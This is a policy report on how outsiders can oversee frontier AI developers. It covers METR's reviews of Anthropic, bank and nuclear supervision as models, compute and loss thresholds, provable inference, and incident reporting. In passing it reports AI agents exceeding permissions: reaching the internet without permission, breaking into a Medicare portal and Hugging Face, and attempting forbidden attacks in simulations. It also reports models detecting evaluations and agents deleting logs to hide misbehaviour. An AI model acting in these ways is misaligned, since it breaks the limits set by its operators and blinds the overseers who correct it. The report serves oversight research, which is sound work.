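Suppose AI doubles a company's effective labor and the company also doubles its research compute. The rate of progress then doubles, but the extra labor alone would have raised it to only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times the old rate, so less than half of the increase comes directly from AI. Without extra compute, effective labor would have to rise to about 3.5 times its old level to double the rate of progress.

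Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because the compute that trains a finished model is different from the compute that researchers use for experiments. But part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was indirectly responsible for some of what that compute contributed.

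#### Anthropic's account in August

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The company was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

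The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

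METR and Anthropic had similar numbers. The confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could say with much confidence whether the true value was above or below 2, and Anthropic's public wording hid that uncertainty. METR also had three more months of data, so progress since July may explain part of the difference between its November estimate and Anthropic's August account.

#### What readers can check

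Readers can recalculate the trend from the published scores and rerun some benchmarks on Anthropic's released models, but they have to trust the scores for unreleased models. They can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic also removed key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks that might slow the research.

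METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain, so even someone who saw all of it might not be sure what it shows. Publishing it would let others try different interpretations, which is a better reason for openness than suspicion that METR misread it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report, but wants Congress to see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

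Anthropic also limited the investigation by dropping a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. METR's reporting of these problems counts in its favor, but the compute check is still missing.

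### What changed because outsiders looked

Anthropic's correction about the training pressure on Opus 4 is the clearest case of outsiders changing a company's conclusion. Anthropic already had the information in its records, but its staff apparently did not look closely enough until METR asked. The correction did not change the overall verdict that the risk was very low.

Later reviews also led to revisions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the company to update the public version. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from models that automate research, and again expected changes. Such revisions improve the argument and could help readers a good deal without making the models any safer.

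The November assessment may have influenced a more important conclusion, Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. At the start of that week, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met it. The timing suggests that METR had some influence, but Anthropic had already been close to saying so. It based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

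There is less evidence that companies have changed their conduct. Bot Mutiny reports that outside testers found gaps in the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, in exercises that METR published in March and October 2026. It adds that OpenAI says it has since fixed the gaps that affected systems in use, but that METR has not verified this. After the 2025 review, Anthropic proposed steps to avoid unnecessary training pressure on the reasoning of future models. There is no public sign that any of METR's four assessments delayed a release or stopped a training run.

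It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without outside review, because AI companies, unlike the factories in Gujarat, have no comparison group. Anthropic's own staff also reviewed the 2025 report and might have found the error about training pressure a few weeks later. A company could test this by giving METR a random half of the sections in its next risk report before publication, then having a second team search the whole report for errors. If the sections METR had seen contained far fewer errors, the difference would be due to outside review.

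The companies also volunteered, and three of the four assessments concern only Anthropic. A company that invites criticism is probably more willing than most to act on it. METR's record is therefore weak evidence of how reluctant companies would respond, and outside oversight matters most for those companies.

METR's four assessments also aren't independent. If METR tends to overlook a certain kind of problem, it may have overlooked it every time. One reason to trust the November result is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it probably didn't just find what it was looking for.

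METR's verdicts of low risk also go out of date quickly, because they depend on what the models can't do. In October 2025, METR agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. By the following February, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Although a 50% success rate isn't reliable, the argument METR had endorsed less than four months earlier no longer covered Anthropic's best model. In October 2026, METR again gave limited capabilities as its main reason for agreeing with Anthropic, and that agreement concerned models from July.

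## Should governments supervise AI companies as they do banks and nuclear plants?

METR could assess Anthropic only because Anthropic let it. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, suggests that Amodei's pledge to embed evaluators may last because it could help the companies avoid legislation. If so, voluntary access depends partly on the threat of compulsory access. Governments can already compel access to banks and nuclear plants, and several writers on AI policy want that power extended to AI companies.

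### How nuclear inspectors and bank examiners work

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, stations two resident inspectors at every operating plant. Giving them offices on site makes sense because many of the problems there are physical. According to Bennett, nuclear supervisors have much the same access to documents and staff as bank supervisors, and both can attend internal meetings. A plant must correct every violation, and the NRC can order it to shut down.

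In March 2026, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted for a smaller reactor inspection program. Together with changes from 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, it cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency justified the cut by pointing to 25 years of safe operation. It also dropped five inspection procedures that had found few problems, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A new AI supervisor would have no such record to help it decide which checks to drop.

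Bank supervisors rely less on being on site. In 2014, the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such teams spend most of their time reading the bank's reports, some of which arrive daily, on its business, risks and internal controls. Bank employees are not allowed to discuss work over personal email or messaging services, so that supervisors can obtain the messages later.

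According to the Federal Reserve, the teams can change their plans for coming examinations based on what they learn from reports and regular meetings. In "horizontal" examinations, they ask several banks the same questions so that a bank with unusually weak controls stands out.

Supervisors usually rate each bank once a year, from 1 (best) to 5, on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to markets. A bad rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and can mean it needs approval to change its directors or senior managers. Supervisors can also fine a bank, remove its officials, order it to stop an unsafe practice or hold up a merger. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, writes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally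 binding, but banks usually follow it.

Many of these powers are much newer than bank supervision. In the nineteenth century, the federal supervisor's main penalty for a national bank that broke the rules was to close it. This could deprive local businesses of credit, so the supervisor often let breaches pass. In 1966, Congress added the power to remove bank officials and the power to order banks to stop unsafe practices. It added fines in 1978. An AI supervisor who could only ban models would have a similar problem. If a company kept poor logs, banning a model that millions of people use would be out of proportion, so the supervisor would probably do nothing.

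### Proposals for AI

Peter Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only when it can achieve their aim, no other kind of regulation can, and the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion. He thinks frontier AI passes this test, partly because fixed rules would quickly go out of date.

In a summary for GovAI, Wills describes a system in which the law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute, unless they accepted supervision. Companies would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information and sit in on internal meetings, so they would know about models deployed internally. At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one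 company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's license. Wills favors this approach because officials could learn about the technology before anyone wrote detailed rules for it.

Bennett builds on Wills's work by asking why continuous supervision by dedicated teams exists in finance and nuclear power but hardly anywhere else. He identifies five conditions:

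- **Gaming:** companies learn to satisfy predictable reporting rules without becoming safer.
- **Complexity:** outsiders need years of attention to understand a single company.
- **Speed:** safety can deteriorate between scheduled examinations.
- **High stakes:** accidents cost enough to justify an expensive system.
- **Few companies:** the government can afford a team for each.

Bennett thinks AI meets them all, though he is least sure about gaming. He also warns that the existing systems may be partly due to politics, since nuclear accidents attract so much attention. Their existence therefore doesn't prove that governments should supervise those industries so closely.

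Wills and Bennett both want officials to supervise companies rather than approve models one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, similarly argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. One practical reason, according to the policy writer Anton Leicht, is that many of the worst risks come from decisions inside a company, such as how to set up a training run, and the moment to intervene may come long before there is a product to test. OpenAI made such a decision when it let its agents' test continue after the June alarm.

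Leicht therefore proposes permanent oversight by private evaluators acting on the government's behalf. A few of them would read the company's Slack, search its logs and ask to speak to executives. Leicht prefers private evaluators because they have more expertise than the government and already know the companies' safety teams. Several government departments are also competing to control AI policy, and a team built inside one of them could be sidelined if another won. Leicht also thinks putting government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive.

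Under Leicht's plan, evaluators could investigate and warn, but officials would have to decide whether to act. Wills would give the same people both the information and the power to act on it. Leicht's approach protects companies from an overbearing inspector, but it adds a step in an emergency, when an official who has not followed the company closely would have to decide quickly.

Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time, so he would accept the White House telling AI companies by phone what it wants. This would probably work as long as the companies feared the administration. But evaluators would then depend on the president's interest in the subject instead of the companies' goodwill, and that interest could be just as temporary.

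### Does AI meet the conditions?

AI most clearly meets the condition that there be few companies to supervise. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier, compared with 54 nuclear power plants and the eight bank holding companies that get the fullest supervision. Assigning a team of 20 to each of six companies would take 120 people. The number of companies may grow as today's capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, and an American supervisor would have no authority over developers in China.

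The stakes are harder to establish. Bennett assumes that the risks of AI are at least roughly as large as those of banking and nuclear power, while Wills acknowledges that many of the most serious AI risks are still speculative. Supervision could be worthwhile even if a disaster is unlikely. If each of the 120 supervisors costs $500,000 a year, the total is $60 million. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, the supervisors would pay for themselves by reducing its annual probability by 0.06 percentage points. These figures are invented, but salaries are probably not the main cost. If supervisors delayed every new model by a month, the lost benefits could easily exceed $60 million, and someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely could reasonably object to supervision.

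AI companies have a strong financial incentive to game supervision, and a surprise visit would not stop their models from recognizing when they are being tested (evaluation awareness). A supervisor would need evaluators' technical methods as well as a bank examiner's legal powers.

AI companies are complex in a different way from banks. Investors can't tell how carefully a bank made its loans, but a supervisor can check the bank's files. An AI company may not understand its own model, so a supervisor could learn everything the company knows and still not know whether the model is safe. This limits what supervision can achieve, although it would have been less of a problem in OpenAI's case, where staff saw several of the warning signs.

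Bennett also acknowledges that AI lacks agreed measures of safety. Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor's core would be damaged, and banks estimate how much they might lose in a bad market. Nothing comparable exists for a frontier model. He thinks this makes flexible supervision more suitable than fixed rules.

The history of banking gives him some support. As Tarullo points out, regulators can measure the pollution coming out of a factory, but nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure. So regulators use substitutes, mainly how much capital (money to absorb losses) the bank has. Until 1985, American regulators had no binding rule even on capital, and supervisors largely used their judgment to decide how much risk was too much. An AI supervisor would have to begin in much the same way.

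But a supervisor can't easily make a company change something without a standard to show that it falls short. Nor can the public easily tell whether the supervisor is doing a good job. Congress never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, and Tarullo thinks this is one reason people can blame supervision for almost any bank failure. Because AI lacks such measures, supervisors have to rely more on their own judgment, which companies can then resist more easily.

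In their work on the history of bank supervision, Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe it as shared risk management, in which banks handle the everyday risks and the government can't escape responsibility for the rest. The government insures deposits and lends to banks that run short of cash, so it has a financial reason to watch them and valuable support to withhold. It gives AI companies no such guarantee. A license like the one Wills proposes would give a supervisor something to withhold, but supervision would have to be justified by the harm AI could do to other people, as it mostly is for nuclear plants.

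### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

It is hard to measure how much safer supervision makes banks. A bank that survives because an examiner objected to a risky plan looks like any other bank, and the examiner's letters are usually confidential. Failures get much more attention, so they make supervision look worse than it is. Studying them is still useful for finding out where supervision fails.

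Silicon Valley Bank relied heavily on deposits too large for government insurance to cover in full, and it stood to lose money if interest rates rose. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the next day. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

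Three days later, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, asked for a review. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), staff not directly involved in supervising the bank wrote the review in under seven weeks. They could interview the supervisors and read their records and internal messages.

From 2019, the supervisors issued 54 findings, which are formal demands that a bank fix something, and 31 were still open when the bank failed. In November 2021, they identified flaws in its plan for raising cash in an emergency. Sixteen months later, the bank had only partly fixed them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. The supervisors also saw weaknesses in how the bank handled interest rate risk in three successive annual examinations, but issued no finding about them until November 2022. They were planning to lower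 the bank's rating for this risk when it failed.

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* called the supervisors' approach "too deliberative." Staff kept gathering evidence and looking for consensus. In interviews, they described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to prove more before acting. In 2021, for example, staff told the bank to expect a formal agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

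Silicon Valley Bank's growth made this worse. In 2018, the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of the bank by at least three years. Senior officials also worried that supervisors would apply the stricter standards too early. The Federal Reserve put together a larger team for the bank only after it crossed the threshold in February 2021. The new team inherited a good rating from the old one, which made the rating harder to lower.

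Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, gave a different explanation to the House Oversight Committee (2023). He said supervisors already had considerable powers and needed to direct them at the core risks to a bank's finances. A bank lobby has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the list of open findings gives it some support. Thirteen of the 31 findings concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity, six concerned liquidity, and one concerned interest rate risk. The count doesn't show how serious each finding was. Still, supervisors who had worked through the same list faster might have improved the bank's computer security before its finances.

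The Federal Reserve was reviewing itself, with the benefit of hindsight, and one bank is too little evidence to judge how well supervision works in general. Tarullo also warns against reading too much into individual cases, but he expects serious failures to recur even under officials who want strict supervision. The heads of an agency can't easily tell whether their supervisors are examining the right things. If agency heads respond by standardizing the work, they may discourage the judgment the job requires.

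Delays like these would matter more in AI. In sixteen months, models' time horizons would grow about twentyfold at METR's latest doubling time. With a compute threshold, the supervisory team could again arrive too late, because a company might go from well below the threshold to the frontier within a year. It would be better to assign the team as the company approaches the threshold, even if the full requirements apply only later.

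Banking also has a partial remedy for regulators' hesitation. After many savings and loan institutions failed in the late 1980s, Congress told regulators to sort banks into categories by how much capital they hold. When a bank falls into a lower category, the regulator must take certain steps and may take others.

An AI supervisor could apply the same idea to events that are easy to recognize, even without a measure of overall risk. For example, if an agent reached the internet without permission during a test, the company would have to stop the test and get the supervisor's approval before restarting. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using forbidden internet access. Automatic rules can't cover dangers nobody has foreseen, so supervisors would still need discretion to handle those.

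### More inspections or better-chosen ones?

A supervisor with more staff could inspect more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested whether this works, again with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants, assigned the extra visits at random, and compared these plants with others inspected at the usual rate. The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly.

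The likely explanation is that the random visits mostly went to the wrong plants. They found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. When it used its own judgment, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits to those it expected to pollute most. Duflo and colleagues then used data from the experiment to model how the regulator chose its targets. In the model's simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

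The small effect of doubling inspections comes from the experiment itself, while the factor of three also depends on the model's assumptions. Even so, the study gives reason not to judge oversight by the number of checks. A law that required an AI supervisor to double its random checks of every company's training runs might achieve little if the serious problems were concentrated in a few runs.

Random selection is better than letting the company choose what evaluators see, but it may be worse than letting an honest, well-informed inspector choose. A supervisor could combine random checks with chosen ones. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 internal projects have a serious problem, and the supervisor has time to examine 10 projects. On average, random selection would find one problem. If suspicious-looking projects are three times as likely as average to have a problem, examining only those would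 find three, and examining eight of them plus two random projects would find 2.6. The mix finds slightly fewer problems per round, but over several rounds it helps the supervisor learn whether it is overlooking problems in projects that don't look suspicious.

The regulator in Gujarat had poor information about which plants were polluting, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Continuous monitoring of AI could be useful even if it missed some faults, because a supervisor could use a steady flow of incident reports and figures on agents' behavior to decide where to look more closely. It would probably help less than in Gujarat, though. A factory with old equipment tends to keep polluting, so last year's readings are a good guide to this year's, whereas a new model may fail in ways its predecessor never did.

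### Capture of supervisors

Discretion is valuable only if supervisors use it for the public's benefit. Supervisors can be captured, meaning that they come to serve the companies they oversee. This can happen through friendship, as critics fear with embedded evaluators, or through career hopes, as when an examiner goes easy on a bank that might later offer a much better-paid job. Bennett thinks supervision is especially vulnerable to capture because supervisors choose what to investigate and how severely to respond, and do much of this in secret.

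Wills lists remedies from existing supervision:

- moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, and doing more of the work away from its offices;
- making them wait several years before taking a job at a company they supervised;
- examining the same issue at several companies together;
- dividing the work between agencies, and having other organizations review it;
- hiring people with different outlooks and appointing a devil's advocate.

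Five years is too long in AI, where a supervisor could see several generations of models in that time. Replacing a third of each team every year would bring in new people while most of the team still knew the company well.

Making supervisors wait before taking an industry job would make it harder to recruit people who could earn far more at an AI company. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract some of them. A shorter ban covering only the companies a person had supervised would put off fewer candidates, but there are only three to six companies at the frontier, so even that could rule out much of the industry.

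Comparing companies looks more promising. METR avoided such comparisons in its report on rogue agents, but a government supervisor with a legal right of access wouldn't need to. If one company took a month to investigate alarms that the others investigated within a day, even a supervisor friendly to that company would find it hard to excuse the difference.

Having a second organization check the supervisors is less reliable than it sounds. Every year from 2019 to 2022, the Federal Reserve's headquarters in Washington rated its San Francisco branch's supervision of both regional and large banks "strong" or "effective". In 2022 it also praised the branch's team responsible for Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had a state supervisor as well. Extra reviewers help most when they use different methods and have no stake in the first team's reputation.

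The review of Silicon Valley Bank emphasizes pressure from within the Federal Reserve to go easier on banks, and doesn't attribute the delays to capture by the bank. Neither rotation nor a waiting period would have changed that pressure. Political leaders can also weaken supervision by cutting its resources. From 2016 to 2022, American banks' assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3%, and Tarullo notes that the Federal Reserve has since planned to cut that staff by a further 30%.

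The NRC faces similar criticism. In April 2026, it announced that it would phase out an inspection program in which it stages mock terrorist attacks on nuclear plants every three years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) blames growing interference from the Trump administration.

Private evaluators are less exposed to this kind of pressure, because a new administration can't cut METR's staff. That is a good reason to keep them even if a government supervisor takes over the main job. They could examine some of the same companies and publicly report anything the supervisor missed, if the law gave them access that neither the companies nor the supervisor could withdraw.

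## What can be monitored without working inside a company?

Outsiders can learn a good deal about AI companies from a distance, without the legal right of access that private evaluators may never get and no government has yet given itself. Some methods still need the company's help, but much less than an embedded evaluator does.

| Method | What outsiders see | Who collects it | How often | What it mostly misses |
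|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting compute | Chips, data centers, the size of training runs | Governments, cloud providers, research groups | Every few months for data centers, once for each training run | What the chips are doing |
| Technical proof | Which model produced an answer | Customers and evaluators | Every answer or a random sample | Whether the model is safe |
| Incident reporting | Failures the company noticed | A public authority or independent investigators | After each incident | Failures nobody noticed |
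| Protected disclosure | What employees know | Regulators, boards, journalists | Whenever someone comes forward | What no employee saw |
| Public testing | How released models behave | Independent testers | At each release | Unreleased models |

### Counting chips and operations

Compute is easier to monitor than research ideas because it takes up space and uses electricity. Outsiders can estimate a site's computing power from chip sales, building permits and satellite photos of cooling equipment. The research group Epoch AI, in *Our latest work*, estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Such estimates need frequent updates because the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

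These estimates show where the chips are, but not what they are being used for or for whom. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had computing power equal to fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide. A large data center might be training a frontier model or doing something else, such as recommending videos.

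Governments can get closer by asking companies about individual training runs. The size of a run is roughly

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed used × seconds

An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second. If a company uses 40% of that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, such as 29,000 H100s working for 100 days. The company can calculate the size of the run before starting it, so a law can impose duties before there is a model to test.

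#### The 10^26 threshold

California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. A 2023 White House order, since revoked, used the same threshold. The European Union uses a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk."

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification mentioned in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post.

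The threshold therefore excludes some of the models that most need to be covered. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information at launch and report serious incidents only for frontier models, so most of Anthropic's 2026 releases seem exempt from these duties. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold. A competitor with equally good methods but a slightly smaller budget might never train one, and could then sell some of the world's best models without being subject to the law at all.

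The disclosure also showed how little outsiders knew. Kaplan said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had estimated that the Opus 4 models used about three times the threshold, and has since lowered that figure. Anthropic had given a hint in early 2025, when it said in a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, though the company expected future models to be much bigger. A regulator that relied on outside estimates would probably apply the law to the wrong models, so it has to get the compute count from the company and check it against the company's records.

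California lawmakers could lower their threshold to the European figure, which would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example. But any fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it takes log(10)/log(g) years to fall tenfold. An older estimate, for 2012 to 2023, puts g at about 3. For 2023 to 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60.

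| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall tenfold | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 6.7 months | 13.5 months |

At the fastest rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than the European threshold in seven months. The higher estimates come from a line drawn through the most efficient models of each period, so a few unusual models could change them a lot. But they are the right estimates to use here because they measure how few operations a follower needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached.

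A company's total spending on compute may be a better trigger. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A law that applied to any company spending over $1 billion a year on compute would have covered Anthropic from about 2024, however efficient its models became. It would also fit the argument that governments should regulate large developers instead of individual models, but it would miss a small company that cheaply copied a dangerous capability.

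#### Other signals from training

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words),

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it)

A model has a low loss when it gives high probabilities to the words that come next. Better methods lower the loss even when compute stays the same, so a limit on loss avoids the main weakness of a limit on operations.

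OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, and outsiders used it to calculate that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). But OpenAI had measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so other people couldn't repeat the measurement.

Loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns later. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own alignment risks. Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can escape monitoring and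 how much AI contributes to building new systems.

Companies could also cheat on a loss limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some words in the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) and expect auditors to notice anything so crude. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, so they would still need access to the company. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than none.

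Outsiders could also monitor how companies divide their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each company log every job its chips run and publish a breakdown every two weeks, which an outside auditor would check. In one of their examples, 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities and 19% to serving customers. Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company says don't improve capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 5% of the compute used by such projects were mislabeled, the sample would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of including at least one mislabeled project, but someone would still have to recognize it from the company's description.

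Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to use computers outside the scheme or stretch the definition of harmless research. They believe extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and said outside evaluators would monitor it. So far, the only known attempt at an outside check is the one Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment.

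### Proving which model answered

Someone who sends a question to a company's model can't tell which model answers. Evaluators have a related problem, because the company might give the public a different model from the one they tested. In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that lets outsiders check. It works in three steps:

1. The company publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without revealing them.
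2. When the model answers a question, the company's software also produces a proof that the model with those weights generated that answer.
3. The customer or evaluator checks the proof on an ordinary processor.

The proof is a zkSNARK, a type of cryptographic proof that is much quicker to check than to produce and keeps the weights secret. If a different model had written the answer, the company would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

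FlashProve's main drawback is the amount of computing it needs. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds.

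A company could keep the cost down by proving only a sample of its answers. At 72 times the normal cost, proving one answer in every thousand would add about 7% to the computing bill. The evaluator would have to choose the sample after the company had answered. Otherwise, the company could use the right model only when it expected a check. If it used the wrong model for 1% of answers, requesting proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers would have about a 95% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.99^300).

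The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. But the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. No one has formally verified the software that produces the proofs.

Even a perfect proof only identifies the model, so it is most useful together with a test. An evaluator could test a model in March and use a proof in June to confirm that customers were still getting it, which is more reliable than looking for changes in the style of its answers. The proof wouldn't show whether the company had changed the filters around the model or given it a web browser, or what other models the company was running internally. OpenAI could have proved which model wrote every ChatGPT answer without revealing anything about the agent that broke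 into the Medicare portal.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. An inspector checking those limits would also need evidence about training. Chips could in principle sign a record of the work they do, but the record would be of little use if the company could tamper with the chips or use some without declaring them.

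### Reporting and investigating incidents

A law can require companies to report serious failures to a public authority within a fixed time. Such a rule covers internal models, costs little and needs no permanent staff at the company. But the deadline normally starts only when the company notices the failure. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour rule would have brought OpenAI's warning forward from 10 September to 15 August at the latest, but it would not have shortened the weeks it took OpenAI to notice the failure.

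Mandatory reporting may discourage companies from looking for incidents, because they can't report what they haven't found. It also makes companies with good monitoring look worse, because they find more incidents to report. American aviation reduces the first problem by being lenient toward people who come forward. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA program can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. An AI regulator could similarly punish concealment and poor monitoring more severely than the incident itself.

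A report also gives only the company's explanation of what happened. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents. It outlines the questions an investigation should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. METR focuses on the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, while an ordinary security investigation would concentrate on how the intruder got in and what it took.

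Tendencies are harder to investigate than break-ins because one incident can't show how often a model would do the same thing again. Investigators with access to the model could rerun the task several hundred times, changing one condition at a time. If the model broke out in 30% of runs with the original instructions but only 2% when they clearly forbade internet access, unclear instructions would explain most of the problem. If the rate stayed at 30%, the company couldn't fix the problem by writing better instructions.

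*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for such behavior. After the summer's break-ins, AISI gave OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra similar cybersecurity tests in which other AI models simulated its surroundings, so it couldn't harm anyone. It carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such actions, so the result shows what the model would attempt but not whether the filters would have stopped it.

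Reports and investigations both depend on records, so if an agent deletes its own logs, the company may never have anything to report. METR warned in October that as AI systems start to cover up evidence of their misbehavior, companies should treat the tools that record the systems' actions as critical to security.

### Protecting staff who speak up

Employees can report things that chip counts and tests can't show, such as a manager who ignored an alarm or a risk report that left out a bad result. When OpenAI's staff let the agents' test continue after the June alarm, a colleague who disagreed could have warned someone outside. Most people won't take that risk without an authority that can lawfully receive confidential information and some assurance that they won't lose their job.

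Employees who speak out may lose more than their salary. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares worth large sums if they criticized the company. It dropped these terms after they became public. SB 53 adds protection against retaliation for staff whose work includes managing the most serious risks. An engineer in another department who discovered such a risk might have to rely on more general laws.

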